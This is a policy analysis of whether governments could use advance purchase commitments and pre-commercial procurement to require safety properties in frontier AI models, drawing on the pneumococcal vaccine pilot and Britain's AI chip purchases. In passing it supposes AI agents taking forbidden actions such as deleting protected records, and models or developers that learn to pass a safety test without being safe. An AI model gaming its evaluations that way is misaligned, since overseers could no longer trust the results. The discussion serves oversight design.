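# Using government purchase commitments to require safety properties in frontier AI models

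## How a government purchase could carry a safety condition

Governments already buy AI models, and the terms of a purchase can cover more than a working product. A buyer can ask for evidence that the product is safe, or ask to see how the supplier makes it. Several researchers and advocacy groups want governments to include such terms when they buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a more ambitious version, the government promises the money before the model exists, so that the developer knows the safety requirement while it is still deciding how to train the model.

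Suppose that in January 2027 a government promises to buy $500 million of model use during 2029 from any developers whose models pass a safety test. The test runs each model as an agent with access to files, email and a web browser. A model passes if it takes a forbidden action, such as deleting records that its instructions protect, in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. The government publishes the test's design along with the promise. Developers whose models pass each get a share of the orders at a fixed price, and the rest get nothing, however much they spent. As of December 2026, no government appears to have promised anything like this for a frontier model, so much of the evidence on whether it would work comes from other products.

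### What kind of promise this is

The imagined contract is a purchase commitment, which is a binding promise, made before a product is ready, to buy it if it meets stated conditions. It is also an advance market commitment (AMC), because any supplier that meets the published standard can claim the money. The same promise made to one named developer would be an advance purchase agreement. The published list of minimum properties is the target product profile, which here has one entry.

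Economists designed advance market commitments (AMCs) for vaccines. In the version that *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes, donors pledge to top up the price of a new vaccine that meets technical benchmarks, provided that the maker keeps its own price close to the cost of production. Donors first tried this with a pneumococcal vaccine. In June 2026 Britain announced a £150 million AMC for chips that run trained AI models. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says the chips must outperform the current state of the art, but this test includes no safety property. The first chips are scheduled to go live in early 2028, according to *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, a notice from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT). At least one government has therefore accepted a gap of a year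 and a half or more between promise and use in AI.

AMCs are a form of what *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) calls pull funding, which pays for a result once someone delivers it. Push funding pays for the work beforehand, whether or not it succeeds. A pull payment has to be large because it must attract firms that will mostly fail. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* works through the case of a vaccine to cut methane from livestock, assuming that each attempt costs $1.8 million and has a 3 percent chance of success. For a 70 percent chance that at least one attempt works, a funder needs about 40 independent attempts (1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70), and the reward has to make all 40 worth starting. Frontier models differ from such vaccines because developers train them anyway, for commercial customers. An AMC for these models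 therefore needs to cover only the extra cost and risk of passing the safety test, but developers can also do without it.

Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) is a competitive form of push funding. The European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement* describes how a public buyer pays several suppliers at once for research and development, moves from design to prototype to a first batch for testing, and drops some suppliers after each phase. The suppliers keep their intellectual property. The buyer may take a small first batch but doesn't promise to buy in volume. Britain opened a similar £100 million scheme in August 2026. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* lists technology for testing the security and resilience of AI agents as one of the scheme's first four challenges. This funding could produce better tests, but it doesn't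 require frontier model developers to pass them.

Some neighbouring instruments look similar on paper:

- A prize also pays only for success, and GSA's *Prize competitions*, the US government's guide for agencies, points out that it rewards work already done and sets fewer rules than a contract. The winner of a prize need never supply anyone. Under an AMC the money follows units that somebody actually takes.
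- A grant supports a public purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2022), a federal agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own direct benefit or use, and a grant when its main purpose is to support or stimulate some public purpose. If the agency expects to be substantially involved in the supported work, the instrument is a cooperative agreement. Buying model use for civil servants falls under procurement. Paying a developer to make its model safer for everyone looks more like a grant.
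- An ordinary contract clause attaches to a purchase that the government is making now, usually of a product already on sale. Governments are at home with this. One of the designers of the pneumococcal AMC, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, suggests that they find it hard even to imagine paying for something that does not exist.
- A law binds every firm within its scope, including firms that sell the government nothing.

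In any industry, an early promise to buy has an advantage over an ordinary clause because it addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. A firm that spends on research before bargaining over price is in a weak position, since the buyer knows the money is already spent. Expecting this, the firm spends too little on research. Kremer and colleagues treat this problem as a central reason to commit before the firm invests.

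Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related shortfall in a model of the AI market. A single provider of a language model decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains over access fees with several competing firms, which bear the cost of any accidents. Safety training makes the language model worth more to the firms, but the provider pays the full cost of the training and gets only part of the added value through bargaining. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. The shortfall is presumably larger for catastrophic risks, since most of the people harmed would not be customers of the provider or the firms.

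### Three kinds of condition

The imagined contract requires a safety property, which is a feature of the model itself. A government could ask for less. An evaluation condition requires the model to be tested in a stated way but doesn't require a particular result. An access condition lets the buyer or an outside evaluator examine the model, the developer's records or the developer itself. The table gives an example of how each requirement might apply at three points in a model's life.

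| | Before training | Before release | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property | The published pass mark gives the developer a target when it chooses data and training methods | A model that misses the mark cannot earn the orders, so the developer retrains it or gives up the sale | An update that misses the mark stops payment |
| Evaluation condition | The developer agrees to run set tests at intervals during training | An outside tester runs the stated test before launch | The tester repeats the test after each major update |
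| Access condition | The buyer sees the training plan and the developer's safety policy | An evaluator gets the model some weeks early | The buyer can inspect incident records and interview staff |

Timing is the main reason to consider a commitment made years ahead. An agency that signs an ordinary contract today is mostly buying a model that has already been trained. The contract's terms can affect how the developer releases updates or handles incidents, but not the choices that produced the model. To influence how a model is trained, the government has to set its terms before training starts, or write terms that extend to the developer's next model.

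Proposals often mix these kinds of condition. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments require an independent audit before they buy AI services for high-stakes sectors such as health and defence. The buyer would specify the risks covered, the level of assurance and the auditor's accreditation. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, so the proposal combines evaluation with deep access. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), asks for federal contracts to depend on a completed evaluation before deployment and on a green light for release. The first requirement is an evaluation condition, but the second also needs a standard of safety, written or not, because somebody has to decide which models get the green light.

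### Six premises

For the imagined contract to make frontier models safer, six things have to be true.

1. Specification: someone can describe the safety property precisely enough to put it in a contract. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, suggests an AMC for devices that would limit a data centre to running models and prevent it from training them, but is pessimistic about describing a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) in comparable detail.
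2. Verification: the buyer, or a tester whom the buyer trusts, can tell whether a given model has the property.
3. Reach: the condition changes how the developer trains and manages its models. A developer might otherwise pass with a heavily filtered government edition and train everything else as before.
4. Leverage: the sale is worth enough for the developer to accept terms that it would otherwise refuse.
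5. Buyer's will: the government wants safety enough to ask for it, and enough to turn away a more capable model that fails.
6. Credibility: the promise is lawful, and developers believe that the government will keep it.

A little arithmetic shows how several of these interact. Let V be the profit that a developer expects from the sale, and C the extra cost of trying to meet the condition, including any delay to its other business. Let p be the chance that its model passes and q the chance that the government then pays as promised. A developer that cares only about money will try if

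p × q × V > C.

With V at $100 million, p at one half and q at 0.8, the promise justifies spending at most $40 million on extra safety work. Leverage depends on how V compares with C, and credibility is q. A vague specification or an unreliable test makes p hard to estimate, and may also let a developer raise p by training for the test without improving safety. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué give a simpler version of this limit for procurement rules in general, which is that compliance has to cost less than the public contract is worth.

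A bare evaluation condition needs much less. The contract has to describe a test but not the score that counts as safe, which removes the hardest part of specification. The buyer must check that the right model was tested under the stated conditions, but need not settle whether a good score predicts good behaviour in use. Because the model only has to be tested, p is close to 1, and C is usually small, so modest leverage is enough. An agency can also put the clause in a contract it is signing this year, so nobody has to believe a promise about 2029. The clause still has to be lawful, and the government still has to want the information. The reach needed depends on the purpose. Testing the delivered model gives the buyer information even if it doesn't change training, but a government that wants to change training needs as much reach as it would for a stricter condition.

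Much the same is true of access conditions, with the added difficulty that a buyer cannot easily tell what the developer has left out. Brundage and colleagues call this the problem of completeness, and they judge that the levels of audit that could rule out serious deception are not yet feasible.

Experience suggests that governments can get some testing and access without buying anything. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House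 pivots toward safety* (2026). But these agreements are weaker evidence than they seem that governments don't need leverage, because the major frontier developers are already federal suppliers and want more government business, as Tillipman points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026).

### Buying compared with regulating

Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to a survey by the law firm Mintz, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). A developer covered by such a law cannot avoid it by declining to sell to the state. The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary framework. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and expressly disclaims any licensing regime.

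A legal minimum level of safety and a purchase commitment also differ in who pays. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one cuts the provider's profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider from the market. A purchase commitment uses taxpayers' money to offer the provider revenue in exchange for the investment.

Buying and regulating overlap. An agency can make participation in government testing a requirement, so that a bidder without it is ineligible, or what Tillipman calls a discriminator, which improves a bidder's rating. Tillipman expects discriminators to become requirements, so that testing would work like a license even though no statute called it one. The most encouraging precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, in which Congress required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. The requirement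 covered only federal purchases, but it changed the commercial market because vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their ordinary products than to maintain a separate federal line, and other buyers began asking for the same documentation.

That precedent is the main argument for buying safety. A government can use the purchasing powers it already has, without waiting for a licensing law that may never pass, and developers get paid for the extra work. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, which draws on interviews with employees of seven US cities, describes procurement as one of the few tools governments have in the absence of federal regulation of AI vendors. Early purchases might also help later laws. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that rewards for safety can produce the benchmarks and institutional skill that any broader rules would need.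 The government's conditions can also reach developers that haven't signed a government contract, because a contractor that builds on someone else's model may have to pass its obligations on to that supplier, an arrangement known as flow-down.

Opponents can accept all of this and still object that a purchase condition binds only developers that want the sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend procurement rules but acknowledge that some frontier developers do not sell to government agencies. They cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that gives little priority to outside customers. A developer that finds the terms too expensive can decline them and train whatever models it likes. Compliance will tend to cost the most for developers whose current practice is furthest from the standard, so the firms whose conduct the condition was supposed to change are the most likely to decline.

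## Advance market commitments and the vaccine record

The best-documented advance market commitment (AMC) is a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Donors announced it in 2007 and closed it in 2020. Its designers had to specify an acceptable vaccine before they bought any, and find someone who could judge whether a real vaccine met the specification. A government that wanted to buy safer AI models would have to do both for AI models. It would also rely on the same economic theory, which starts from the hold-up problem.

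### The hold-up problem in numbers

Suppose that a vaccine would be worth $100 million to a group of countries and that a firm could develop it for $60 million. Assume for simplicity that doses cost nothing to make. The project is worth $40 million more than it costs, so it ought to go ahead. But the firm has to spend the $60 million before it can negotiate a price. By then the money is spent whether or not they reach a deal, so the two sides bargain over the full $100 million. If they split it evenly, the firm gets $50 million and loses $10 million on the project, so a firm that expects this outcome won't develop the vaccine.

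If the countries instead sign a contract beforehand to pay $70 million for a working vaccine, the firm makes a $10 million profit and the countries gain a net $30 million.

Hold-up also affects how much a firm supplies. Say the vaccine exists and a second factory, costing $30 million, would produce doses worth another $50 million. The firm expects to get half of that, or $25 million, in bargaining, so it stops at one factory.

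Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, formally model this kind of bargaining, with a donor negotiating on behalf of a low-income country with a supplier that has already invested. They also point out that buyers of vaccines for poor countries have little money, and that unvaccinated people get some protection free when their neighbours are vaccinated. An AMC has to make up for all these problems at once.

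### Tying the money to capacity

Kremer and colleagues show why the obvious design, a subsidy on every dose until the fund runs out, works badly when there is only one supplier. A $1.5 billion fund that pays $3.50 a dose covers about 429 million doses. A firm that can make 200 million doses a year collects the whole fund in a little over two years, and a firm that can make 55 million collects it in just under eight. Since a bigger factory brings in the same total sooner, the supplier builds a small one and collects the money more slowly.

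The proposed solution is to tie the subsidy to the capacity a supplier commits. In the pilot, a supplier that promised to meet 15 percent of the annual need could collect at most 15 percent of the fund.

Snyder, Begor and Berndt simulated the difference in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, using round numbers close to the pilot's. In their simulation, countries want 200 million doses a year for ten years. Each dose costs $3.50 to make and sells for $3.50, plus the subsidy while it lasts. Each dose of annual capacity costs the supplier $4 to install. The table gives the resulting supply in millions of doses a year, with and without the cap on a supplier's share.

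| Scenario | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 200 | 55 |
| Two suppliers | 200 | 187 |
| Three suppliers | 200 | 200 |
| One supplier, and only it knows its production cost | 164 | 85 |
| One supplier, and demand is equally likely to be 200 million or nothing | 0 | 37 |
| One supplier, and capacity costs $10 a dose | 0 | 32 |

With a single supplier, the cap raises the net benefit to society from $1.7 billion to $9.1 billion. The cap matters less when there are several suppliers, because they race each other for the fund even without it.

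The last two rows show the risk of a stricter condition. With the cap, the fund pays $7.50 for each dose of annual capacity ($1.5 billion divided by 200 million), before allowing for interest. A supplier whose capacity costs $4 per dose would accept that, but one whose capacity costs $10 would refuse, and nobody would get any vaccine. Under the looser terms, the second supplier would still have built some capacity. Stricter conditions get more out of suppliers that accept them but make refusal more likely, and there is no reason to expect safety conditions to be different.

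### Near and distant targets

The 2022 model's main finding about design is that the best AMC depends heavily on how far along the product is. When a vaccine is in late trials, most of the research is over and the money mainly buys factories. The funder can read the trial results but knows less than the manufacturer about production costs. When a vaccine is years away, the money has to pay for research, and the funder may have little idea whether the technology will work at all. Sharing the fund among several suppliers also does more harm at this stage, because money reserved for later entrants shrinks the prize for the first supplier.

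A distant product is also harder to describe. A vaccine could meet every line of a specification written ten years earlier and still not be one that any health ministry wants. The need for it could also disappear. Kremer and colleagues imagine a working malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineers have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. They suggest a market test, in which each country must pay a small part of the price and donors pay nothing if no country is willing to pay its part. They think this test matters much less for a product that is nearly finished, since everyone can see what they are getting.

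When the target is near, by contrast, firms with a product almost ready have a strong incentive to lobby for a specification that includes their own approach and shuts out a rival's.

### The pneumococcal pilot

In 2007, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the programme.

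The pneumococcal AMC targeted a product that was already close to completion. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and GSK and Wyeth (which Pfizer later bought) had vaccines covering more strains in late trials. Early interest in AMCs had centred on malaria, but Snyder and colleagues explain that planners moved to pneumococcus because the disease was so deadly and the programme could show results quickly.

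Gavi projected a need for 200 million doses a year by 2015. A manufacturer that committed to supply X million doses a year for ten years would get X/200 of the fund. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which earned each company 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. The contracts capped the long-term price at $3.50 a dose. The fund added $3.50 a dose until the manufacturer had used up its share, so the manufacturer received $7.00 for those doses. The $225 million covers this subsidy for about 64 million doses, a little over a fifth of the 300 million in each contract.

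The scheme gave manufacturers less certainty than its name suggests. They had to supply up to 30 million doses a year on request, but Gavi didn't have to request any. UNICEF, which bought the vaccines on Gavi's behalf, reduced this risk by guaranteeing to buy part of GSK's promised output whatever the demand. The guaranteed share started at 20 percent and fell by five percentage points a year, reaching 10 percent in year three. In the simulation, when demand is uncertain, guarantees of this size raise supply from zero to the full 200 million doses. Snyder and colleagues argue that whoever has most control over a risk should carry it. Once trials have shown that a vaccine works, donors can do more than its manufacturer to get it into clinics.

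The $1.5 billion was also the smaller part of the bill. If manufacturers had supplied all 200 million doses a year for ten years, Gavi would have needed another $6.3 billion, beyond the countries' own contributions, to pay the ordinary price of $3.50 a dose. Snyder and colleagues think this funding may have been the manufacturers' biggest uncertainty.

### How a vaccine qualified

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote the product specification. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* sets minimum requirements, of which these are the main ones:

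- Strains: the vaccine must cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of invasive (serious) infections in the target region, and must include types 1, 5 and 14.
- Safety: side effects must be comparable to or milder than those of the vaccine already licensed.
- Dosing: a child needs no more than three doses in the first year of life, and can have the first at six weeks or earlier.
- Packaging: the vaccine comes in containers of one dose or a few doses, and keeps for at least 24 months at 2 to 8 °C.

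Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, a companion document from December 2008, gives the reasoning behind these. The 60 percent figure shows how much evidence a single number can need. In a trial in The Gambia, a vaccine that prevented half of all invasive pneumococcal disease also cut child deaths by 16 percent, and economists had already used that trial to show that vaccination was good value. Across all trials, pneumococcal vaccines prevented about 88 percent of the invasive disease caused by the strains they covered. To prevent half of all such disease, a vaccine therefore has to cover strains responsible for 0.50 ÷ 0.88, or 57 percent, of it. A vaccine with six or seven strains could reach 60 percent in every region. Reaching 80 percent would have taken two to eight more strains in most regions and 14 more in Asia, and fewer manufacturers can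 make vaccines with more strains.

Gavi required every attribute to be "unequivocal and measurable". Once the profile was in force, the committee in charge could loosen it but not tighten it. The strain requirement stayed tied to a 2008 analysis, even if later data showed a different mix of strains. These rules protected manufacturers from another form of hold-up, in which the buyer might change its requirements after they had invested.

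The same protection would be awkward for an AI model. Models change much faster than bacteria, and a test that is hard in 2027 might be trivial by 2029, when the government could no longer raise the standard. The vaccine profile partly avoids this problem. Some of its requirements refer to WHO guidance "and any subsequent published guidance", so the standard could change with the science, but only when a body other than the buyer changed it.

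WHO and the Independent Assessment Committee shared the checking. WHO's existing prequalification process for vaccines that UN agencies buy covered safety, immune response, packaging, storage and labelling. The committee, which Gavi describes as impartial, checked the strains, age group, dosing schedule, route of injection and formulation. According to Gavi, its members came from fields such as public health, vaccine economics and contract law, and a separate panel appointed them and reviewed their conflicts of interest.

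The committee worked quickly because WHO had already done the hard part of the evaluation. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2010) records the first ruling. GSK applied on 9 March 2010, WHO prequalified its vaccine on 19 March, and the committee unanimously approved it on 16 April.

That vaccine met the whole profile but introduced a new hazard. GSK supplied it in two-dose vials with no preservative. Health workers were used to keeping opened vials of liquid vaccine for up to 28 days. This was safe for the earlier vaccines, which contained preservatives, but bacteria or fungi could grow in a contaminated vial of the new one. WHO's *Prequalification of one- and two-dose presentations* (2010) describes the response. Vials carried instructions to discard them six hours after opening, WHO organised retraining, and GSK proposed a two-year study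 of side effects linked to mishandling. WHO planned to review the approval after the first year's results.

The danger came from how people used the vaccine, which the profile barely covered. AI agents are likely to have more problems of this kind than vaccines do, because each agency connects them to different files and tools. Besides passing a test before delivery, an agent would need some equivalent of the six-hour label and the follow-up study.

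### What the pilot changed

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and manufacturers were shipping more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccines with saving an estimated 700,000 lives, but this figure does not separate out the AMC's effect.

The pneumococcal vaccines, which Gavi bought under an advance market commitment, can be compared with rotavirus vaccine, which it bought over a similar period without one. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccines had spread at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received them. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, which suggests that its makers expanded capacity more slowly.

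Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the pilot, acknowledge that there is no valid counterfactual, so nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the AMC. Snyder and colleagues also note that a change in funding priorities and early worries about safety in developing countries may have slowed the rotavirus vaccine, so part of the five-year gap probably has nothing to do with the AMC.

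The findings on research are more discouraging. The first outcomes evaluation for Gavi, which covers results up to 2015, concluded that the AMC had very little influence on the pace of research and development. Two vaccines that met the profile were already in advanced development when donors chose the disease, and companies with earlier candidates had technical and regulatory problems that the money couldn't fix. Gavi's final review, which included interviews with 71 experts, likewise found no evidence that the pilot sped up research among products in the pipeline. One new vaccine from the Serum Institute of India did qualify in 2019, but it had also received substantial push funding.

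The pilot did well on supply. Pfizer and GSK expanded their capacity in response to the AMC and its contracts, and the final evaluators credit the pilot with giving manufacturers more confidence in demand. They were also impressed by the development of multi-dose vials, which helped to increase supply and reduce the cost of each dose. Pfizer developed a four-dose vial that qualified in 2016. Gavi's *Advance Market Committee (AMC) Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2016) records committee members' concerns that clinics would waste doses, and that Pfizer was charging almost as much per dose as it did for single-dose vials although its own costs had presumably fallen.

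### The argument about price

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, thinks the donors overpaid. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund, while the Serum Institute received $75 million. MSF argues that a pneumococcal vaccine already existed, that the problem had always been its price, and that the AMC mostly subsidised two companies that faced little competition. It says a price ceiling below $3.50 might have been enough if the designers had known more about the manufacturers' costs. The scheme also did nothing to transfer technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

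MSF also criticises supply. Shortages reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 and delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF blames contracts based on early forecasts that were too low. The final evaluators, however, call the forecasts "structurally optimistic" and say this reduced manufacturers' trust in Gavi. Both may be right, but about different years.

Kremer and colleagues had answered critics of the price a few months before MSF's paper. They say the price should be compared with the lowest one at which the firm would take part, rather than with the cost of making a dose. That lowest price can be well above production cost because the firm has to build capacity and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. A donor who guesses too low may get no vaccine, which is a far bigger loss than the money wasted by guessing too high.

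They put numbers on this by asking when a $2.00 price would have been a better bet than $3.50. Let f be the chance that the lower price drives the manufacturers away, and h the years of healthy life that a dollar buys in some other health programme. A dose of the vaccine is worth about 0.063 healthy years. At the lower price it costs the donors $3.55 in all, including delivery and the subsidy. The lower price is better only if

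f × (0.063 − 3.55h) < 1.50h.

The left side is the expected loss from missing out on a dose, after allowing for what the money would do elsewhere. The right side is what the $1.50 saving would buy. If the other programme spends $1,638 (the average income per person in the eligible countries) per healthy year gained, f has to be below 1.5 percent. If it spends only $150, f can be as high as 25 percent.

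So the case for paying generously is strong unless the money could do much more good elsewhere. But that case doesn't prove that $3.50 was the right price. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in when the price fell to $2.90.

A government buying AI safety would have the same trouble judging what to pay, because only the developer knows what the extra safety work costs, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. MSF wants future AMCs to require suppliers to disclose their costs. That would be a sensible access condition for an AI contract too.

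### Covid-19 and the borrowed standard

Kremer and colleagues describe the financing of Covid-19 vaccines as a variation on AMCs. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, under an advance purchase agreement rather than an AMC. The money was due on delivery, and only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised or approved the vaccine.

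The contract didn't need its own definition of a safe vaccine because the FDA had published its expectations for Covid-19 vaccines in June, including efficacy of at least 50 percent. These applied to every manufacturer, with or without a federal order. The arrangement also kept the safety decision away from the officials who most wanted the doses. The FDA authorised the vaccine that December.

The vaccine pilot relied on WHO much as the Covid-19 contract relied on the FDA. In both cases, the purchase added a financial incentive to meet a safety standard that already existed and had people to enforce it. A buyer of frontier models has no equivalent body to rely on, at least in the United States, where federal testing is voluntary. These precedents are therefore less encouraging than they look, because an AI purchase commitment would have to create the standard.

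### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

Britain's chip scheme is the nearest thing to an AMC in AI so far. The UK government's November 2025 announcement, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, offered up to £100 million to make the state a "first customer" for British start-ups with promising AI hardware. In June 2026, its *UK AI Hardware Plan* raised this to £150 million, as part of a £750 million supercomputer for researchers, and promised a further £250 million for other specialised chips.

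The government wanted chips that beat the state of the art and also wanted British suppliers, but it was vague about how strictly it would insist on them being British. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) complained that the money was for "innovative startups and British firms", with no indication of whether these were two groups or one.

Ministers had planned to choose the winners over the summer. In December they announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) mainly emphasises the 450 jobs the contracts should create, along with apprenticeships and the benefits of more efficient chips.

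None of the purchase conditions that the government has publicised concerns safety or security. Its hardware plan does say that AI systems need to be "secure by design", and mentions flaws in how chips protect memory, an area where the government thinks Britain is strong. But the government put that aim into a separate £18 million research programme, which pays for work in advance, while the £150 million purchase rewards performance. The contracts could contain unannounced security clauses, but the government seems to have kept security out of the purchase, even though it was writing a specification for hardware that did not yet exist. The closest link to AI safety is that the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, may get to use the chips.

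The government has also invested in two of the three suppliers through its Sovereign AI fund, OLIX in August and Fractile in November. These investments may help the companies survive long enough to deliver. But they also give the government, as the buyer, a financial reason to want the chips to pass, so it is poorly placed to enforce a demanding test.

### From a missing product to a missing property

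Vaccine makers had little reason to serve poor countries until donors offered to pay. Frontier developers, by contrast, will build their next models for commercial customers anyway. A government would be paying for a safety property that other customers don't ask for, or don't ask for strictly enough.

The hold-up argument still applies to a safety property. In the first example, the vaccine could be replaced by extra safety work that costs the developer $60 million and is worth $100 million to the government. If the developer expects to get half of that value by bargaining afterwards, it won't do the work, although it will still train and sell the model. But if commercial customers would pay $20 million more for the safer model, the developer expects $70 million in total, $50 million from the government and $20 million from customers, and does the work without a promise. An advance promise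 of $70 million from the government would then only transfer money to the developer. The promise is useful for safety work that the market doesn't reward enough by itself, such as work on rare failures that mostly harm people who aren't customers.

Failure also has different consequences. If an AMC for a vaccine attracts no supplier, the donors keep their money and the situation is unchanged. If a developer turns down an AI commitment, it can still sell the model to everyone else without the safety property the government wanted.

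The best parallel in the vaccine record is probably the four-dose vial. Pfizer had a finished product and rich customers, and the countries Gavi supports needed a modified version of it. The AMC seems to have worked well for this kind of change. But the number of doses in a vial is easy to verify, and donors were happy for only poor countries to get the modified version. A government that wants frontier models in general to be safer gains much less from a modified version that only its own staff use.

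Paying for each unit of use by a model that passes the government's test has the same flaw as the plain per-dose subsidy. The developer can collect the full amount with a small, heavily restricted government edition, just as the vaccine monopolist could with a small factory. To copy the pilot's solution, the government would link the payment to how much of the developer's whole business meets the standard. A developer that applied the safeguards to 15 percent of its model use would get 15 percent of the money. Those terms would be far more expensive for the developer, so they would create the problem shown in the last row of the simulation, where the supplier refuses and the buyer gets nothing.

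The market test doesn't carry over well to AI either. A health ministry that pays part of the price will reject a vaccine it can't use, and a government department would reject a model that was slow or refused ordinary requests. But the department would be much less likely to notice that a model took a dangerous action once in 1,000 runs. Making departments pay a share would protect the government from buying useless models, but not unsafe ones that had learned to pass the test.

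The government also has to choose between a near target and a distant one. If the leading models already almost meet the target, the government can specify it fairly easily and developers can earn the money soon. But the likely result is what Gavi's evaluators found, that the payments went to firms that were already ahead and had little effect on research. A target well beyond current models might change what developers work on. The original AMC proposals for diseases such as malaria were meant to change research in this way, but the pneumococcal pilot never tested whether a distant target would do so.

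## Pre-commercial procurement and its results in Europe and Britain

Under pre-commercial procurement (PCP), a government pays for research one stage at a time, so it can start without the finished specification that an advance market commitment (AMC) requires. This could suit AI safety, because it is hard to specify what makes a model safe. But the payments are small and may not be enough to influence a frontier developer.

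### From consultation to field test

A PCP starts with a market consultation, in which the buyers describe their problem and ask companies what they could do about it. In EU-funded projects this typically involves 70 to 300 companies and researchers, according to *Update on results from completed and ongoing FP7 and Horizon 2020 funded*, Bos's presentation of the European Commission's results up to January 2020. The buyers then invite bids and usually receive between 10 and 50. Each winner signs a framework contract for the whole project and a separate contract for every phase it reaches.

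Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI agent that can update patient records without deleting or disclosing anything it shouldn't. The table shows how the three phases might run. The payments are the ranges Bos gives for EU-funded PCPs, and the safety decisions are hypothetical.

| Phase | Payment per supplier | What the hospitals learn | How safety could decide who continues |
|---|---|---|---|
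| Design | €15,000 to €180,000 | Which approaches exist and what each might cost | Drop suppliers that can't explain how they will limit the agent's access and measure its failures |
| Prototype | €20,000 to €900,000 | Whether the approach works in a laboratory | Give every prototype the same tasks on invented records, and drop those that take the most forbidden actions |
| Field test | €65,000 to €2.7 million | Whether the agent works with real staff and old software | Count incidents and near misses, and recommend only agents that stay under a set limit |

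If the hospitals pay five suppliers €100,000 each for designs, three suppliers €500,000 each for prototypes, and two suppliers €1.5 million each for field tests, the project costs €5 million. Taking all five suppliers through every phase would cost €10.5 million.

The prototype test doesn't need a pass mark, because the hospitals only have to rank the agents by safety. They can also improve the test between phases, because PCP suppliers have been paid for each phase they complete. Under an AMC, a buyer that changed the test halfway would be exploiting firms that had already invested. But the safest of five prototypes may still be too dangerous to use, so the hospitals need a pass mark by the end of the PCP.

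Buyers expect to pay less than they would for research they owned outright, because the suppliers keep the intellectual property and the buyers get only a right to use the results. Bos says this arrangement halves the cost or research risk for buyers, but doesn't show how the Commission calculated that. Supplier ownership has mixed effects on safety, because a supplier that owns a good safeguard has a reason to sell it to other customers but can also keep it from competitors whose products need it.

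The European Commission explains that a PCP is legally a contract for services, so any first products the buyers take must make up less than half of the contract's value. A PCP also falls outside some trade rules that govern ordinary purchases.

To buy larger quantities, the buyers run a separate competition, which is also open to firms that took no part in the PCP. The EU calls this public procurement of innovative solutions. The buyers announce early that they intend to buy a large quantity if the market can meet stated requirements by a set date, and they may test products before inviting bids. This is close to an AMC, except that the announcement isn't binding.

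The two steps could work well together for AI safety. Bos notes that buyers can completely rewrite the specification for the large purchase after seeing the results of the PCP. A government could therefore spend a few million euros finding out which safety test is workable before it offers hundreds of millions for models that pass. Supercomputing centres in five countries did something similar for energy efficiency. Their PCP narrowed five suppliers to three between 2014 and 2018, and a €73 million joint purchase followed. Vendors from the PCP had won contracts in that purchase by the time of Bos's presentation.

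### What the Commission's figures can show

In April and May 2019 the Commission surveyed participants in 11 completed PCPs that the EU had funded under an earlier research programme. It received replies from 94 percent of the 66 contractors and 98 percent of the 46 public buyers.

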